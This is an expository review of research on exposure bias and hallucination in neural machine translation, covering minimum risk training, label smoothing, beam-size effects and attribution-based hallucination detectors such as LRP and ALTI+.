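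A recent analysis of distillation measures exposure bias separately from the quality of the training fit. In Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, a small language model learns to imitate a larger one, and its error splits into two parts:

error on its own prefixes = error on the larger model's prefixes + exposure bias

A small model trained to imitate a larger one can learn from the larger model's full list of next-token probabilities or from a single token sampled from that list. Combining the two gave better results than using the full list alone. The small model imitated the larger one less closely in training, but the exposure bias term fell by more than the training error rose. This suggests that exposure bias can make a practical difference in current models, although the main tests covered reasoning and coding rather than translation.

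The same work distinguishes "bridges", where the next token has to be exact, from "gardens", where several tokens would do. To measure the risk at a given point, it replaces one token, lets the larger model choose all the others, and calculates how much the small model's error increases. By analogy, replacing "found" with "discovered" in "We found him." would be a garden mistake, and beginning the sentence with "Do" would be a bridge mistake. The exposure bias explanation depends on early bridge mistakes, because a model can make any number of harmless substitutions and still translate the source.

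### What the explanation predicts

If exposure bias contributes to hallucination, a model should find it particularly hard to tell a correct translation from a distractor, a random sentence from the training domain. On unfamiliar text, it should give the first words of the correct translation a higher probability than those of the distractor, but give the later words of both similar probabilities. On familiar text, the gap at the start should be much larger. High probabilities for a distractor's later words are weak evidence by themselves, since a good model might also continue a wrong prefix fluently. It would be more informative if those probabilities fell, relative to those of the correct translation, after a change in training.

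Larger beams should produce more hallucinations on unfamiliar text, because they keep unlikely openings long enough for them to overtake candidates that began with more probable words. This increase should be smaller for a model that gives the later words of a hallucination lower probabilities. Greedy decoding should still produce hallucinations whenever the wrong first word is the most probable one.

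Training on the model's own outputs should reduce hallucinations, and it should help more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. If it did, we still wouldn't know whether the model improved because it had practiced with wrong prefixes or because it relied less on the prefix.

If exposure bias makes the model rely too much on the prefix, the source should contribute less to each word after a wrong prefix than after a correct one, and training the model on its own outputs should increase the source's contribution. If wrong prefixes were merely unfamiliar, the model might make more mistakes after them while still using the source as much as before. A decline in the source's contribution towards the end of a sentence would be weak evidence of over-reliance, because a longer prefix does give more information about the next word.

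## Does training on the model's own outputs reduce hallucination?

To test the exposure bias explanation, Wang and Sennrich took models trained on medical text by teacher forcing and trained them further on their own translations. They counted hallucinations on unfamiliar text with and without this extra training. They used minimum risk training (MRT), a method from statistical translation that Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) had adapted to neural models in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*.

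### How minimum risk training works

Maximum likelihood training (MLE) raises the probability of the reference, one word at a time. In MRT, the model writes whole translations, and training then makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. For a source x with reference y, the risk is the average loss of the model's translations:

R(θ) = Σ p(ỹ | x; θ) · Δ(ỹ, y)

The sum runs over every possible translation ỹ and weights each by its probability under the model. The loss Δ grows with the distance between ỹ and the reference. Training minimises the total risk over all sentence pairs. Because the model generates each ỹ, the prefixes contain its own mistakes.

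Nobody can add up every possible translation, so Wang and Sennrich sampled four per source and calculated the average loss of those four. In place of p, they used a weight that sums to one over the four candidates:

q(ỹ) = p(ỹ | x; θ)ᵅ / Σ p(y′ | x; θ)ᵅ

The exponent α controls how much more weight a probable candidate gets than an improbable one. At their setting of 0.005, a candidate a million times as probable as another gets only 7% more weight, so all four get almost equal weight.

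The loss is one minus a smoothed version of BLEU. The smoothing starts the counts of pairs, triples and runs of four at one instead of zero, so a partial match for which plain BLEU would be zero still earns something. Suppose that "Wir haben ihn gefunden." and its reference "We found him." were in the training data, and that the model sampled these four candidates:

| Candidate | Loss | Loss minus the average of 0.49 |
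|---|---|---|
| We found him. | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| We found it. | 0.50 | +0.01 |
| We have found it. | 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Do not pass it. | 0.76 | +0.27 |

Minimum risk training (MRT) makes a candidate translation more probable if its loss is below the average and less probable if its loss is above it. The effect is stronger the further the loss is from the average. "Do not pass it." becomes less probable, but so does "We have found it.", almost as strongly, although it may well be a correct translation. MRT doesn't single out hallucinations because the loss only measures how much wording a candidate shares with the reference translation.

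Shen and colleagues added the reference translation to the candidates. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) found that this can make training unstable, because the model learns to give low probabilities to nearly everything while keeping the reference's probability slightly higher. Wang and Sennrich therefore left the reference out.

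Wang and Sennrich's experiment may understate what MRT can do, because they used only four candidates to save computing. Shen and colleagues used 100, and their BLEU scores rose steadily up to about that number. *Using Context in Neural Machine Translation Training Objectives* (Saunders, Stahlberg and Byrne, 2020) applied ordinary MRT to an English–German model that scored 42.7 BLEU. The score fell to 42.6 with four candidates and rose to 43.5 with eight.

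MRT also needs a model that can already translate. Saunders and colleagues found that training from scratch with MRT didn't work, and suspect that the first samples are too unlike the references for their scores to guide training. Wang and Sennrich therefore trained with MLE first and used MRT only for fine-tuning. Both stages used only medical data, so the model never trained on scripture or subtitles. Any improvement in those domains had to carry over from training on its mistakes on medical sentences.

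### Label smoothing

Wang and Sennrich ran each comparison with and without label smoothing, a common adjustment to MLE that has nothing to do with smoothed BLEU. Ordinary MLE pushes the model to give the correct next word a probability of 1. Label smoothing sets a softer target for each word w in the vocabulary:

target(w) = (1 − ε) · c(w) + ε / V

Here c(w) is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others, V is the vocabulary size, and ε is usually 0.1. With this experiment's vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, the target is just over 0.9 for the correct word and about 0.000003 for each of the others.

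Label smoothing discourages overconfidence. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that it made an English–German Transformer's next-word probabilities better match how often its predictions were right, at least when the preceding words were correct.

Label smoothing also affects the samples that MRT trains on. A model that fits the softer targets exactly gives about a tenth of its probability to arbitrary words at every step, so a random sample of 20 tokens has an 88% chance of containing at least one such word. Müller and Sennrich turned label smoothing off because they wanted unbiased samples. For MRT, the arbitrary words may be useful, since they give the model more mistakes to learn from. This could be one reason Wang and Sennrich found MRT more effective on top of label smoothing, though they didn't test it.

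### The effect on hallucinations

To check their implementation, Wang and Sennrich first applied MRT to a German–English model trained on about 180,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. BLEU rose from 34.7 to 35.2, about the same gain as Edunov and colleagues got with a weaker model. For the main experiment, Wang and Sennrich used the medical collection and the four other test domains of Müller, Rios and Sennrich, and trained each system three times.

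Two native German speakers who had completed bilingual German–English school or university programmes made about 3,600 judgements of the translations' adequacy and fluency. Their agreement was moderate, with kappa values (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) of 0.54 for adequacy and 0.44 for fluency. They gave the same adequacy grade 82% of the time, compared with 61% expected by chance. Each annotator was more consistent when grading the same translation twice (0.79 and 0.77), so the two seem to have applied different thresholds between grades. The exact hallucination rates therefore depend on who did the grading. Comparisons between two systems are safer, provided that both annotators graded a similar share of each system's translations.

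| Training | BLEU, medical | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| MLE, then MRT | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| MLE with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| MLE with label smoothing, then MRT | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

MRT reduced hallucinations by six points without label smoothing and by seven with it. BLEU rose by 0.5 and 0.8 on the unfamiliar domains but changed by only 0.1 on medical text. The MLE models hallucinated on 1% or 2% of medical sentences, so there was little room for improvement. The gains came mainly on unfamiliar text, as the exposure bias explanation predicts.

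Both reductions are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the one without label smoothing is only just significant. With 500 sentences graded per system, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points without label smoothing, and from 1 to 13 points with it. These ranges don't account for random variation between training runs of the same system.

The German–Romansh results are less consistent. For a model trained on legal text and tested on blogs, MRT raised BLEU from 18.0 to 18.7 with label smoothing, but only from 15.8 to 15.9 without it. Nobody counted hallucinations for this language pair.

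MRT seems to reduce hallucination in a way that a general improvement in quality doesn't. Label smoothing alone raised out-of-domain BLEU by 1.5, far more than MRT did, but lowered the hallucination rate by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The model with MRT and without label smoothing had a lower BLEU score than the model with only label smoothing (10.2 against 11.2), but it hallucinated less often (29% against 33%).

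Some of the reduction came from translations that were still wrong. Under Wang and Sennrich's definition, a translation can stop being a hallucination by becoming more accurate or less fluent. They found cases of both but don't say how many of each. "Do not pass it." became "We have found it.", a clear improvement. "Do not drive or use machines." became "Do not apply to dleugner.", which still opens like a medical leaflet but ends with a mangled copy of "Ableugner", the German for "deniers". The annotators graded this one lower for fluency. Wang and Sennrich prefer it to a complete hallucination because at least one word is an attempt at translating the source, and a reader can see that something is wrong.

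Even with MRT, about four fifths of the hallucinations remained. Exposure bias may be only a small part of the cause, or MRT with four candidates may be too weak to remove it. Wang and Sennrich also don't report results from continuing MLE for as long as the MRT stage lasted, so their experiments don't show whether extra training alone helps. Other researchers dispute that MRT's gains come from removing exposure bias at all.

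### Comparing correct translations with random medical sentences

Counting hallucinations doesn't show why they became rarer, so Wang and Sennrich also examined the probabilities that the models gave to individual words. They adapted a method from *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018), which studied models that sometimes copy the source sentence instead of translating it. In the 2018 study's training data, 1% to 2% of the target sentences were largely copies of the source. An English–French model trained on this data gave the first word of a copy a very low probability, but after three copied words it was almost certain to continue copying. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first word, but a wide beam may keep it, and the high probabilities of the later words then soon make it the highest-scoring candidate. When Ott and colleagues replaced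 just 1% of the targets in a clean training set with copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20.

Wang and Sennrich suspected that hallucinations outscore correct translations in a similar way. For each source sentence from an unfamiliar domain, they picked a distractor, a random medical sentence of the same length as the reference. They then measured the probability the model gave each word of the reference and the distractor, given the preceding words of the same sentence. Averaging these probabilities at each position over many sentences gave one curve for references and one for distractors.

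The MLE model gave the reference's words clearly higher probability than the distractor's only at the first few positions. After that, it gave the distractor's words about the same probability, or possibly a higher one, even though the distractor was unrelated to the source. A hallucination that gets past its first few words is therefore unlikely to lose much probability, relative to a correct translation, at any later word.

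MRT raised the probabilities at later positions for both references and distractors, but more for references, and the gap grew during fine-tuning. The curves were similar on medical sources, except that the first few words of the reference had a much larger probability advantage over the distractor's. This fits Wang and Sennrich's explanation of why over-reliance on the prefix does little harm on familiar text.

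The comparison favours the distractors because they come from the model's training domain, while the references include scripture and film dialogue. A medical model will assign high probability to the continuation of a medical sentence, and may assign low probability to a verse even if it makes full use of the source. A strong medical prior could therefore produce the MLE model's curves without any exposure bias. The change under MRT is better evidence of exposure bias, because the sentences stay the same and only the training differs.

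Averages can also mislead here because the probability of a sentence is the product of its word probabilities. Two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as two with 0.99 and 0.01, but the products are 0.25 and about 0.01. If the model gives a few words in the distractors a probability near zero, the distractors could be much less probable as whole sentences than the curves suggest.

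Wang and Sennrich attribute the wider gap to greater reliance on the source, but they do not measure that reliance. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) later set out to measure it.

### Hallucination and beam size

The exposure bias explanation also predicts more hallucinations with larger beams. Wang and Sennrich tested beams of 1, 4 and 50 on the unfamiliar domains. Each cell gives the BLEU score, then the hallucination rate.

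| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 8.9 / 28% | 9.7 / 35% | 9.3 / 37% |
| MLE, then MRT | 9.1 / 24% | 10.2 / 29% | 9.9 / 33% |
| MLE with label smoothing | 10.6 / 27% | 11.2 / 33% | 9.4 / 39% |
| MLE with label smoothing, then MRT | 11.3 / 24% | 12.0 / 26% | 10.9 / 32% |

Hallucinations became more frequent with each increase in beam size for all four systems. MRT lowered the hallucination rate in all six comparisons, by three to seven points. However, for the smallest and largest beams, the annotators graded only 200 sentences per system, too few for the individual differences to be significant.

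The paper's abstract links exposure bias to the harm done by large beams, but it leaves out two features of the table that weaken the link. One is that the MLE models hallucinated in 27% or 28% of cases even with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding has to begin with the most probable word, so a hallucination can't start out less probable than a better translation and overtake it later. The greedy rate is about four fifths of the rate with a beam of 4, the usual size, so overtaking can explain only a minority of the hallucinations at that size. Exposure bias might still explain how the others continue after a wrong first word, but it can't explain why the model chose that word, because the model hadn't generated anything yet.

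This is consistent with the distractor curves, in which the references had the more probable openings, because the distractors were random medical sentences. A hallucination starts with the words to which the model assigns the highest probability, and "Do not" is presumably a much more probable opening than the first words of a typical sentence from the medical test set.

The other omission concerns how much hallucination increases with beam size. Wang and Sennrich report that, with label smoothing, the relative increase was 44% under MLE (from 27% to 39%) and only 33% under MRT (from 24% to 32%). Without label smoothing, the relative increase was larger under MRT (38%, from 24% to 33%) than under MLE (32%, from 28% to 37%), though both rates rose by 9 percentage points. Even with label smoothing, the difference between a rise of 12 points and one of 8 is well within what chance could produce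 in samples of 200. The table therefore supports the claim that MRT reduces hallucination at every beam size, but not the claim that it makes hallucination less sensitive to beam size.

The BLEU scores have a similar weakness. Increasing the beam size from 4 to 50 widened MRT's lead over MLE from 0.8 to 1.5 points with label smoothing, but only from 0.5 to 0.6 without it. The larger beam also lowered the MLE model's score by 1.8 points with label smoothing, compared with 0.4 without it.

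Label smoothing can cause this kind of damage even without exposure bias. *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) shows that a model that fits the smoothed targets multiplies the probability of a translation by roughly 0.9 for every token in it. This leaves about 35% of the original probability for a translation of 10 tokens but only about 4% for one of 30, so wide beams increasingly favour translations that are too short. In the paper's English–German tests, widening the beam from 4 to 200 lowered BLEU by 2.8 points with label smoothing and 2.1 without.

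The effect should be smaller in Wang and Sennrich's experiment because they adjusted their scores for length, which Liang and colleagues deliberately didn't do. But Wang and Sennrich do attribute the MLE model's low certainty at later words to label smoothing, and MRT raised that certainty. Part of MRT's advantage with a beam of 50 may come from undoing this side effect. Label smoothing can't fully explain the hallucinations, since they also increased with beam size in the models without it.

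Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, confirmed that MRT makes BLEU less sensitive to large beams. They fine-tuned a German–English model, trained on a general collection, on TED talks using MRT with five candidates.

| Training | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General collection only | 19.74 | 20.35 | 20.10 |
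| Then MRT on TED talks | 26.98 | 27.08 | 27.09 |
| Then MLE on TED talks | 28.25 | 29.38 | 29.48 |

The small drop in score with the largest beam disappeared after MRT. It also disappeared after ordinary MLE on the same talks, even though MLE still uses teacher forcing. Stable scores with a large beam therefore don't show that a training method has dealt with exposure bias. The large BLEU gain from MRT isn't comparable with Wang and Sennrich's, because this model was trained on text from the test domain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think their methods might also reduce hallucinations, but they didn't measure this.

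Müller and Sennrich attribute some of the hallucinations to beam search. Using the same medical data, they changed how the system chooses its output but not how it was trained. They drew up to 100 random samples from the model and picked the one most similar to the rest, since a hallucination should have little in common with the other samples. This produced fewer hallucinations than beam search, as counted by their automatic rule.

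### Medical abstracts with untranslated titles

MRT can also help when the training pairs are faulty. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, built systems for a competition to translate abstracts from Medline, a database of medical research. When an article isn't in English, the English version of its abstract often begins with a translated title in square brackets, so an English source in the training data may contain a title that is missing from its German target. About 4% of the training pairs contained text in square brackets.

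At test time, Saunders and Byrne's MLE model received an English title in brackets about work-related strain, sleep quality and daytime sleepiness. It output "Zusammenfassung.", German for "Summary." The MRT model translated the whole title. For another title, on whether compression garments help elite canoeists, the MLE model's output was a statement that a study with elite canoeists had taken place, with the garments left out. They consider this the more misleading error because the output looks plausible. The MRT model's translation included the garments but was ungrammatical, and both models left "Additional Case Study" in English.

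The study used a version of MRT that Saunders and colleagues had developed, which scores groups of sentences together. The model generates eight candidates for each sentence in a small batch. The best candidates for all the sentences form one artificial document, the next best form another, and so on. Each candidate receives the BLEU score of its document, so one odd sentence has less influence on training. In the earlier English–German experiment, this version reached 43.4 BLEU with only four candidates, while ordinary MRT had shown no gain.

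For each translation direction, the table compares two systems that Saunders and Byrne entered in the competition, one without MRT and one with MRT on all the abstracts. It gives each system's scores on the validation data and the competition's test set. For German, the system without MRT is a model fine-tuned on all the abstracts with MLE. For Spanish, it is the original model, because fine-tuning with MLE didn't help.

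| Direction | Without MRT: validation / test | With MRT: validation / test |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 41.1 / 39.6 | 41.3 / 39.8 |
| English to German | 32.2 / 32.9 | 33.0 / 33.2 |
| Spanish to English | 48.5 / 46.6 | 48.9 / 46.6 |
| English to Spanish | 47.1 / 45.7 | 47.7 / 46.6 |

The gains range from zero to 0.9 points. We can't learn much about the titles from them, because the human reference may also leave the title out, and then a model isn't penalized for ignoring it. Saunders and Byrne didn't count hallucinations, so the only evidence that MRT fixed this fault is a few examples.

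They also tried removing the training pairs with bracketed text. For MLE, this raised the German-to-English validation score by 0.3 but lowered the English-to-German score by 0.4, presumably because the English sentences with titles still contain useful vocabulary. Deleting only the brackets from the test sentences seemed to improve their translations, which suggests that the model had learned to ignore text in brackets.

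Saunders and Byrne call this exposure bias, meaning that teacher forcing exposes the model to mistakes in the training data, which it then reproduces. Wang and Sennrich use the term differently, to mean that the model never trains on its own mistakes. MRT may help with mistakes in the data because it never directly trains the model to write the faulty target. It only compares the model's own candidates, and if a reference leaves out the title, all the candidates that translate the title score about equally badly, so the faulty pair has little effect.

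The "Zusammenfassung." example also makes Wang and Sennrich's result harder to interpret. The model had an empty prefix when it wrote that word, and only a full stop followed, so over-reliance on a wrong prefix could have done almost no harm. The MRT model still translated the title correctly. If MRT can prevent this kind of hallucination, some of the improvement in Wang and Sennrich's medical model may also have had little to do with wrong prefixes.

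## Do measurements inside the model show it ignoring the source?

Attribution methods can test Wang and Sennrich's explanation more directly than word probabilities can. They trace a prediction back through the network and estimate what share of it came from the source and what share from the prefix. If exposure bias makes a model rely too heavily on its prefix, the source's share should be smaller after a wrong prefix, and larger once the model has trained on its own outputs, as in minimum risk training (MRT).

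### Layerwise relevance propagation

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov used layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), a method developed to find which pixels an image classifier relies on. LRP starts with the score that the network gives to its most probable next word and passes it back one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides each unit's score among the units that fed into it, according to how much each contributed. Voita and colleagues count only positive contributions, so if three units contributed 3, 1 and −2, the first gets three quarters of the score, the second one quarter and the third nothing.

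No score is lost on the way down. At each decoder layer, some of it passes through cross-attention into the encoder and eventually reaches the source words, while the rest reaches the words of the prefix. Dividing by the original score gives

source share + prefix share = 1

(A few operations in a Transformer, such as the one that makes attention weights sum to one, don't simply add up their inputs. For these the method uses an approximation.)

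The source share could be high even if the model misinterpreted the source, for example by treating "gefunden" as the name of a drug and generating a sentence about that drug.

LRP also gives no separate share to what the network has learned in training, including patterns typical of medical leaflets. This matters most for the first word, where the source share is 1 by definition because there is no prefix yet. If the medical model began with "Do" only because so many leaflet sentences do, LRP would still attribute the entire prediction to the source. *TPA* (2025), which studies language models that answer from retrieved documents, splits each word's probability more finely, into seven parts. One part is for the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

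### The source share after right and wrong prefixes

Voita and colleagues trained an English–French Transformer on a million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test sentences of equal length. The source share fell as the model produced more of the translation, with a large drop at the end marker. This doesn't necessarily mean the model relies too much on the prefix, since a longer prefix is also more useful for predicting the next token.

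They then replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated French sentence. The source share dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long. They concluded that the model easily falls into a hallucination mode, but they supplied the prefixes themselves and measured only the next prediction, so the model never wrote a hallucination. After ten words of an unrelated sentence, it would be reasonable for even a very good model to rely on the prefix. The one-token result is stronger evidence, since a translator can often continue correctly after one odd word.

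Voita and colleagues also found that the model used the source more when continuing its own translations than when continuing human ones, and that its reliance was concentrated on fewer source words. They suggest that the model's translations are easier to continue because they contain fewer rare words and stay closer to the source's word order. This result is some evidence against the exposure bias explanation, because it shows that a prefix doesn't weaken the source's influence merely by coming from the model. Wang and Sennrich's version of that explanation could still be right, because it concerns early mistakes on unfamiliar text, and these were mostly sound translations of familiar text.

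To see whether training could change the shares, the researchers fine-tuned a model with MRT, using 50 sampled candidates per source plus the reference. They also trained two models with word dropout, a simpler method that replaced 10% of the words in either the source or the target prefix with random ones. The table compares the source share of these models with that of an ordinary model.

| Training | Source share, model's own prefixes | Source share, random prefixes |
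|---|---|---|
| MRT | Higher | Higher (the highest of all) |
| Random words in the target | Higher | Higher |
| Random words in the source | About the same | Lower |

These are the changes that the exposure bias explanation predicts. The last row is a control, showing that noise in training doesn't automatically increase the use of the source. A model seems to rely less on whichever input was noisy. Random words don't look much like a model's own mistakes, so the change in the second row probably occurs because the prefix became less reliable during training, not because the model learned to recover from realistic errors.

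The source share also generally rose as Voita and colleagues increased the training data from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. All of these models were trained by teacher forcing, so the training method can't be the only thing that affects how much a model relies on its prefix. This fits the theoretical argument that teacher forcing does harm only when combined with another limitation, such as too little data. The medical model was trained on about 1.1 million pairs, near the bottom of this range.

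### Hallucinations with a higher source share

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues used the same version of LRP to examine hallucinations that a model had generated itself, which none of those experiments had done. They trained an English–Chinese Transformer on 18 million sentence pairs, then slightly altered 50,000 source sentences from the training data. They kept the cases in which the model had translated the original sentence reasonably well but its translation of the altered sentence shared almost no words with the first translation.

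Misspelling words produced 623 hallucinations, capitalising words produced 270, and inserting a token at the start produced 1,307. In one case, a passage began by saying that Republicans Abroad were not running a similar election. After five letters were removed, the translation became a notice about administrators' right to delete comments, which looks like standard website text.

Xu and colleagues compared each hallucination with the same model's proper translation of nearly the same sentence. The source share was slightly *higher* for the hallucinations, by about 0.1. There were clearer differences in how the source's contribution was distributed. They measured what proportion of the source words made a large contribution, and how similar the pattern of contributions stayed from one part of the translation to the next. The table gives the average difference between hallucinations and proper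 translations in standard deviations, first using LRP and then raw attention weights.

| Measure | Looping hallucinations: LRP / attention | Other hallucinations: LRP / attention |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of source words with a large contribution | −1.05 / −1.03 | −1.13 / +0.51 |
| Similarity of the pattern over time | +3.16 / +1.92 | +2.16 / −1.10 |

According to LRP, hallucinations depended on fewer source words, and on largely the same words throughout the output. The first row probably overstates the difference, because the researchers set the threshold for a "large" contribution where the gap was widest. For hallucinations that didn't loop, attention weights showed the opposite on both measures, so if LRP is right, relying on attention alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about them.

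A fixed pattern of source contributions could explain how a model with a high source share can still write something unrelated to the source. In a normal translation of "Wir haben ihn gefunden.", "Wir" should matter most for "We" and "ihn" for "him". If "Wir" provided most of the source's contribution at every step, the source would give the decoder almost no information about which word should come next. The order and content of the sentence would then have to come from the prefix, even if the prefix's share were well below one half.

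Xu and colleagues found no sign that hallucinations depend unusually on the marker at the end of the source. The marker supplied 10.8% of the source's contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in proper translations. In hallucinations, the contribution was unusually high at the beginning of the source, even when the misspellings or capitals were scattered throughout the source.

### A test on talks and European law

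To check whether the same patterns occur without altered input, Xu and colleagues trained a detector with fewer than 400 parameters on about 1,000 examples made from altered sentences. They tested it on unfamiliar text, using TED talks for the English–Chinese model and European Union law for a German–English one. Most of the test outputs had low automatic scores. Human annotators judged 111 of the 408 Chinese outputs and 189 of the 423 English outputs to be detached hallucinations.

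The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen output of any other kind. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | European law, German–English | TED talks, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Source contributions from LRP | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| The same, without similarity over time | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| Attention weights in place of LRP | 70.1% | 68.6% |
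| Low probability of the translation | 37.7% | 49.8% |

The fixed pattern was therefore the most useful sign of hallucination on natural text too. But the detector didn't use the total source share, so this test can't show whether that share was high or low in these cases. The evidence that it is slightly higher during hallucination comes only from altered sentences.

The last row conflicts with Guerreiro and colleagues' result on familiar text, where low probability was the best warning sign of hallucination without a reference translation. On European law, the German–English model tended to give its hallucinations higher probabilities than its other translations. Xu and colleagues found that a hallucination can have a high probability if it uses common words, and a faithful translation can have a low one if it uses rare words. A strong prior from the training domain would make hallucinations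 more probable than correct translations when the source has too little influence to raise a correct translation's probability above that of a stock phrase.

The detector sometimes missed hallucinations in which the model had mistranslated a long stretch of rare or unseen words. Xu and colleagues distinguish these errors from failures in how the model generates the translation. Some outputs may therefore be unrelated to the source because the model processed it incorrectly, and more attention to the source wouldn't necessarily help.

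### ALTI+ and natural hallucinations

Other researchers found a low source share in hallucinations, using a different attribution method. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* introduced ALTI+, which treats the output of each attention block as a sum of vectors, one for each input. An input gets a larger share if its vector is closer to the sum. With y for the sum and yⱼ for the vector from input j, the share is proportional to

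max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − yⱼ‖)

where ‖ ‖ means adding up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the sum is (4, 2), made up of (3, 2) from a source word and (1, 0) from the prefix. The size of the sum is 6. The source vector is at a distance of 1 from it and the prefix vector at a distance of 5, so they score 5 and 1, or 83% and 17%. ALTI+ then multiplies these shares along every path through the layers and adds up the paths that lead back to each word.

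The method leaves out the decoder's feed-forward layers and the final step that turns a vector into word probabilities, so it estimates what contributed to the decoder's final vector but can't show why one word got a higher probability than another.

The method's developers provoked hallucinations by putting an unknown-word marker in the prefix, and the source share collapsed in those outputs. This agrees with the random-prefix experiment, but both results depend on prefixes that researchers altered. The developers also found a much lower source share when a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. They suspect that a prefix in a language with little training data affects the model much as a damaged prefix does.

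Dale and colleagues were the first to try ALTI+ on natural hallucinations, using the German–English outputs that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected. They averaged the source share over all the words in each translation and treated a low average as a sign of a possible hallucination. The precision figures are for detectors set to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

| Detector | All hallucinations: AUC / precision | Fully detached: AUC / precision |
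|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 83.0% / 13.9% | 93.5% / 31.0% |
| Low source share | 84.9% / 12.5% | 98.7% / 67.4% |

Source share detected fully detached hallucinations with more than twice the precision of probability, but it was no better than probability at detecting all hallucinations together. Dale and colleagues think this may be because they averaged source share over the whole translation, so a few words with a low share have little effect. The strongly but not fully detached hallucinations formed two groups, one with source shares like those of fully detached ones and the other with shares like those of ordinary errors. Human annotators had put both groups in the same category, although the network seems to have produced them differently.

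The advantage of source share didn't carry over to other languages. Dale and colleagues used HalOmi, which covers 18 translation directions, to measure how often a detector ranked a worse hallucination as more suspicious than a milder one or a translation with none. Ranking by low probability gave the correct order 79% of the time, and ranking by low source share did so 74% of the time. But for individual words, source share did better than probability.

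They also compared each word's probability with its probability given an empty source. This comparison is close to the evidence term in Bayes' rule. For widely used languages, it detected hallucinated words better than the ordinary probability did.

### Why the results might differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers produced the hallucinations. Dale and colleagues made a set of artificial ones by shrinking the output of every cross-attention layer to 30% of its normal size. On these, source share was right 83% of the time and probability 72%, whereas probability did better on natural hallucinations. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had deliberately reduced how much the source contributed, which is what source share measures. Random prefixes may similarly exaggerate the role of a low source share.

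Xu and colleagues altered the source instead and let the model write its own prefix, but they analysed only the first 15 tokens of each translation, from sources 30 tokens long. If the model comes to rely on the prefix gradually during a hallucination, most of that shift could happen after the 15th token.

The type of hallucination also matters, at least for large language models. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, gave two language models five example translations before each source sentence. For Tower, a model adapted for translation, a low source share detected full hallucinations with an AUC of 97.3% from German to English and 88.7% from English to Russian. For Llama 2, the general model that Tower is based on, the AUC was 52.3% from English to Russian, barely better than guessing. Llama 2's hallucinations usually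 weren't exact copies of one of the examples, but Tower's usually were, so its output was attributed to the copied example.

But differences in the type of hallucination probably can't fully explain why Xu and colleagues' result differs from the German–English one. Their hallucinations shared almost no words with the proper translations, so many were presumably fully detached, and Dale and colleagues found source share most useful for that type.

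The attribution methods disagree even about normal translations. With LRP, Voita and colleagues found that the source's end marker contributed more than any other source token, and in the English–Chinese experiment it contributed about three times an equal share. With ALTI+, its contribution was close to zero. The models were different, but the gap is large, so the two methods could easily disagree about hallucinations too. None of these studies applied both methods to the same hallucinations. The German–English dataset would suit this comparison because the model and the human labels are public. Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ for it because LRP takes more computing.

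### Attention from the first word

Attention weights are much easier to obtain than LRP or ALTI+ scores, and Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) showed in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* that they can help detect hallucinations. Their detector measures how much a translation's attention over the source differs from an even spread and from the attention in good translations. On the German–English dataset, it outperformed all earlier detectors that used only the translation model. On HalOmi, Dale and colleagues found that their own version of the detector was right only 53% of the time.

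A likely reason is that a token can get a high attention weight without passing much information to the decoder. The weights must sum to one even when the decoder needs nothing from the source. According to *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, the decoder can then put the weight on the end marker, which adds almost nothing, and use information from the prefix instead. This is normal when the next word depends mainly on the prefix, as the last piece of a split word does. It may also explain why almost all the translations that Guerreiro and colleagues flagged for this pattern were correct.

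In the multilingual model behind HalOmi, about three quarters of the attention went to the end marker in most parts of the cross-attention. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that language tags and punctuation also attract attention in this family of models, regardless of what the sentence says.

Within a single model, attention can still help identify hallucinations. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) compares attention in all six decoder layers of the German–English model across 324 hallucinations and 2,882 correct translations. Attention moved about a third less from one word to the next in hallucinations than in correct translations. In fully detached hallucinations, the same source position usually received the most attention at every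 step. A detector based on this had an AUC of 95.7% for fully detached hallucinations, but only 67.2% for strongly detached ones and 50.8% for loops.

The fixed pattern resembles the one LRP showed in the English–Chinese model, except that loops had the most static pattern in that model. Perhaps attention follows the repeated phrase in some loops and stays fixed in others.

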